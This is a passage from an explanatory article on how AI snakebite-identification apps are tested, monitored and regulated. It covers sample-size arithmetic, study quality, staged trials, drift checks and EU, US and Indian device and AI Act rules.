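Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 600 dangerous snakes and no misses, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%.

If 30% of bites come from dangerous snakes, collecting 600 dangerous cases takes 2,000 bites with both a photo and a confirmed snake. If only one patient in five has both, it takes 10,000 patients, which is probably more than any single rural hospital could provide.

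A test that allows no misses is also hard on good tools. One with a true miss rate of 0.1%, five times better than the limit, would still miss at least one of 600 snakes about 45% of the time. A bigger test can allow a few misses and still show a rate below 0.5%:

| Misses allowed | Dangerous cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 1 | About 950 |
| 2 | About 1,260 |
| 3 | About 1,550 |

With 1,260 cases and two misses allowed, the same tool would pass about 87% of the time. The researchers have to choose the number of cases and allowed misses in advance, because if they start with 600 cases and add more whenever a miss turns up, a bad tool gets extra chances to pass.

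Most published tests are much smaller. Hosemann and colleagues gave each app 24 photos of dangerous snakes, so even a perfect score would have left an upper limit of about 12% on the miss rate. Manna and colleagues tested their network on 107 venomous snakes. A perfect score would have lowered the limit to 2.8%, but the network missed seven, which puts it at about 12%. Bolon and colleagues used enough photos (23,673), but hobbyists took them, and such photos can't establish a miss rate for bite patients, however many there are.

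The same arithmetic applies to each species. If a tool misses none of ten kraits, the upper limit on its miss rate for kraits is 26%. Few hospitals will ever see 600 kraits, so the published results should give the number of cases for each dangerous species next to its upper limit, counting multiple photos of the same individual as one case.

### What reviewers found in the research

In 2023, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of AI snakebite identification using a checklist for medical AI and rated one as high quality. Most had flaws in how the researchers understood and prepared their data, validated the model and planned for its use. Reported accuracy ranged from 72% to 98% for photos of snakes and from 80% to 100% for photos of wounds.

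The review nevertheless concludes that AI can identify snakes quickly and accurately. This is hard to reconcile with its own grades for study quality, because accuracy figures are untrustworthy when validation is poor. Yong and colleagues repeat the conclusion in their article on emergency toxicology without mentioning study quality. The review predates the newest models, but lower error rates don't make up for weak testing.

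Researchers already have reporting standards for such tests. STARD and its AI extension, STARD-AI, cover studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under STARD, researchers report whether their cases were consecutive, whether the people who set the reference identity had seen the tool's answer, and how they handled inconclusive results, which for a photo tool include abstentions. TRIPOD+AI applies to models that estimate a patient's risk. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in live care, SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of trial results. A tool can be dangerous even if its paper complies with all the standards, but readers would be able to tell from the paper.

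### From silent running to a trial

A tool that passes tests on stored photos should next run silently, processing each new photo as it arrives while staff treat the patient as usual without seeing its answer. This exposes problems those tests miss, such as a messaging app that shrinks every picture or a server that returns no result.

During silent running, the software may report a krait just as a doctor is sending the patient home. Staying silent could let the patient die, but speaking up changes the care that the researchers are trying to observe. Improvising would be hard to defend, so the researchers have to settle in the study plan whether anyone should intervene, probably by having an independent doctor review urgent alerts.

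In the next stage, a few trained staff see the tool's answers, but the normal observation period still applies. The researchers record each time an answer changes the plan, and whether the change was right. A trial that measures patient outcomes makes sense only after that. It should randomise clinics instead of patients, because a nurse who learns something from the tool with one patient can't forget it with the next.

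Death is the most important outcome and the hardest to study. A trial would need nearly 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.5% of patients, and more to account for similarities between patients at the same clinic. A realistic trial would measure how quickly patients who need antivenom receive it, how many patients receive it unnecessarily, and how many envenomed patients are sent home. Yong and colleagues call for more prospective trials of AI in poisoning care generally.

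An app for the public needs its own trial because its users decide alone. Among people who report a bite, developers could randomise how the app words its refusal to identify the species, provided every version tells them to go to hospital. They could then phone these people to ask how soon they left.

### Watching for drift

A tool can pass every stage of testing and still get worse later. Snake ranges shift, phone cameras change, and a company may update the model behind an app without telling the clinic. The answer rate, the share of photos flagged as unknown, and the mix of species named are easy to track and can give warning of a problem. If the answer rate jumps from 70% to 90% in a month, somebody should find out why before treating it as an improvement.

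These signs don't measure how many answers are wrong, so experts have to check a random sample. The sample must include confident "harmless" answers, which nobody would otherwise look at again. If 1% of those answers are wrong, a check of 50 has a 39% chance of finding at least one mistake, while a check of 300 has a 95% chance. The clinic also needs a way to report a missed snake, a record of which version gave each answer, and the authority to switch the tool off. After an update, the developer should repeat the stored-photo test before the new version is used for patients.

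### When is an app a medical device?

Whether the law requires any of this testing depends largely on the app's intended purpose. In the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating an injury. An app that uses a photo of the snake to advise a patient whether to seek antivenom is very probably a medical device, while a field guide for hikers is not, even if someone consults it after a bite.

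US law similarly covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease or other conditions. It exempts some decision-support software for health professionals who can check the reasoning, but not software that analyses medical images, and it's unclear whether a photo of a snake counts as a medical image. An app that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for that exemption, although the US Food and Drug Administration chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk apps. India has regulated medical software since 2020, and the manufacturer's intention also determines whether a product is covered there.

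A "for education only" disclaimer is therefore evidence of the developer's intention, but regulators in all three places can also look at how the developer advertises the app. If the developer claims on the store page that the app can show whether a bite is dangerous, a disclaimer in the terms of use won't cancel that claim.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a similar position on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that a foreseeable use counts as part of the intended purpose unless the provider explicitly excludes it throughout the documentation, promotion and terms of service. Such an exclusion probably keeps general chatbots out of these rules, even though people ask them about snakes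 that have just bitten someone.

Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* notes that almost all medical device software in the EU falls into at least Class IIa, which means that its maker can't certify it alone and a notified body, an independent inspection organisation, has to assess it. Software whose advice could lead to death can fall into Class III, the strictest. The maker of a tool that clears snakebite patients would have trouble arguing for a lower class.

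### The dates for the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. An identification tool can become high-risk by two routes, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both:

| Route | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
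| A use on the Act's own list, such as emergency patient triage | A tool that ranks bitten patients for transport | 2 December 2027 |
| A medical device that needs outside assessment | An app that advises patients whether a bite needs antivenom | 2 August 2028 |

Osborne Clarke points out that a tool doing both jobs must satisfy both sets of rules. A system put on the market before the duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An old, untested app could therefore stay on sale unchanged while a better new one goes through the full process.

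Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published, and it covers quality management.

The second date may soon matter less. The Commission has proposed a reform of the medical device rules that would free medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk duties unless the Commission specifically reimposed some of them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The device rules themselves would still apply. Lawmakers considered a similar change during the 2026 amendments but dropped it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on the device reform in December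 2026. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, would rather have more guidance and stable laws.

### Would stricter rules take away the only tool?

Existing snakebite apps are one reason for stricter rules. Hosemann and colleagues found that many came from outside health systems and had no regulatory oversight. Of the 20 apps whose first aid advice they could check, only three covered every recommended step. One app advised killing the snake for identification and using a constricting band. Someone else has to test these apps beforehand because a frightened user can't.

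But assessment is slow and expensive, and many of these apps are free. Heavy device rules have already caused uncertainty for companies and delayed patients' access to devices, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Yong and colleagues warn that long approval processes may also delay AI tools for poisoning cases. Hosemann and colleagues' review includes three apps for Africa: a field guide that costs $15.99, a free general first aid app, and a free app that offers identification by experts. If the owner of the last app had to pay for a medical device assessment and gave up, users would have only the other two. Some would turn to a chatbot instead, which the stricter rules might not cover.

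European law doesn't govern what a clinic in Kenya may use, but a small developer may not maintain an app for Africa alone. People who lose an app would still have the offline emergency message, which works without a classifier.

It would make sense for the amount of testing required to depend on the answers an app gives. An app that lists hospitals, connects people with experts or warns that a snake may be dangerous can do a lot of good with modest checks. An app that identifies a snake as harmless after a bite should first have to pass something like the 600-case test. Hosemann and colleagues also suggest that app stores require basic facts about each app before listing it. A store could ask for the species covered, the date of the last test and the number of dangerous snakes the app identified as harmless, which an honest developer could easily provide.
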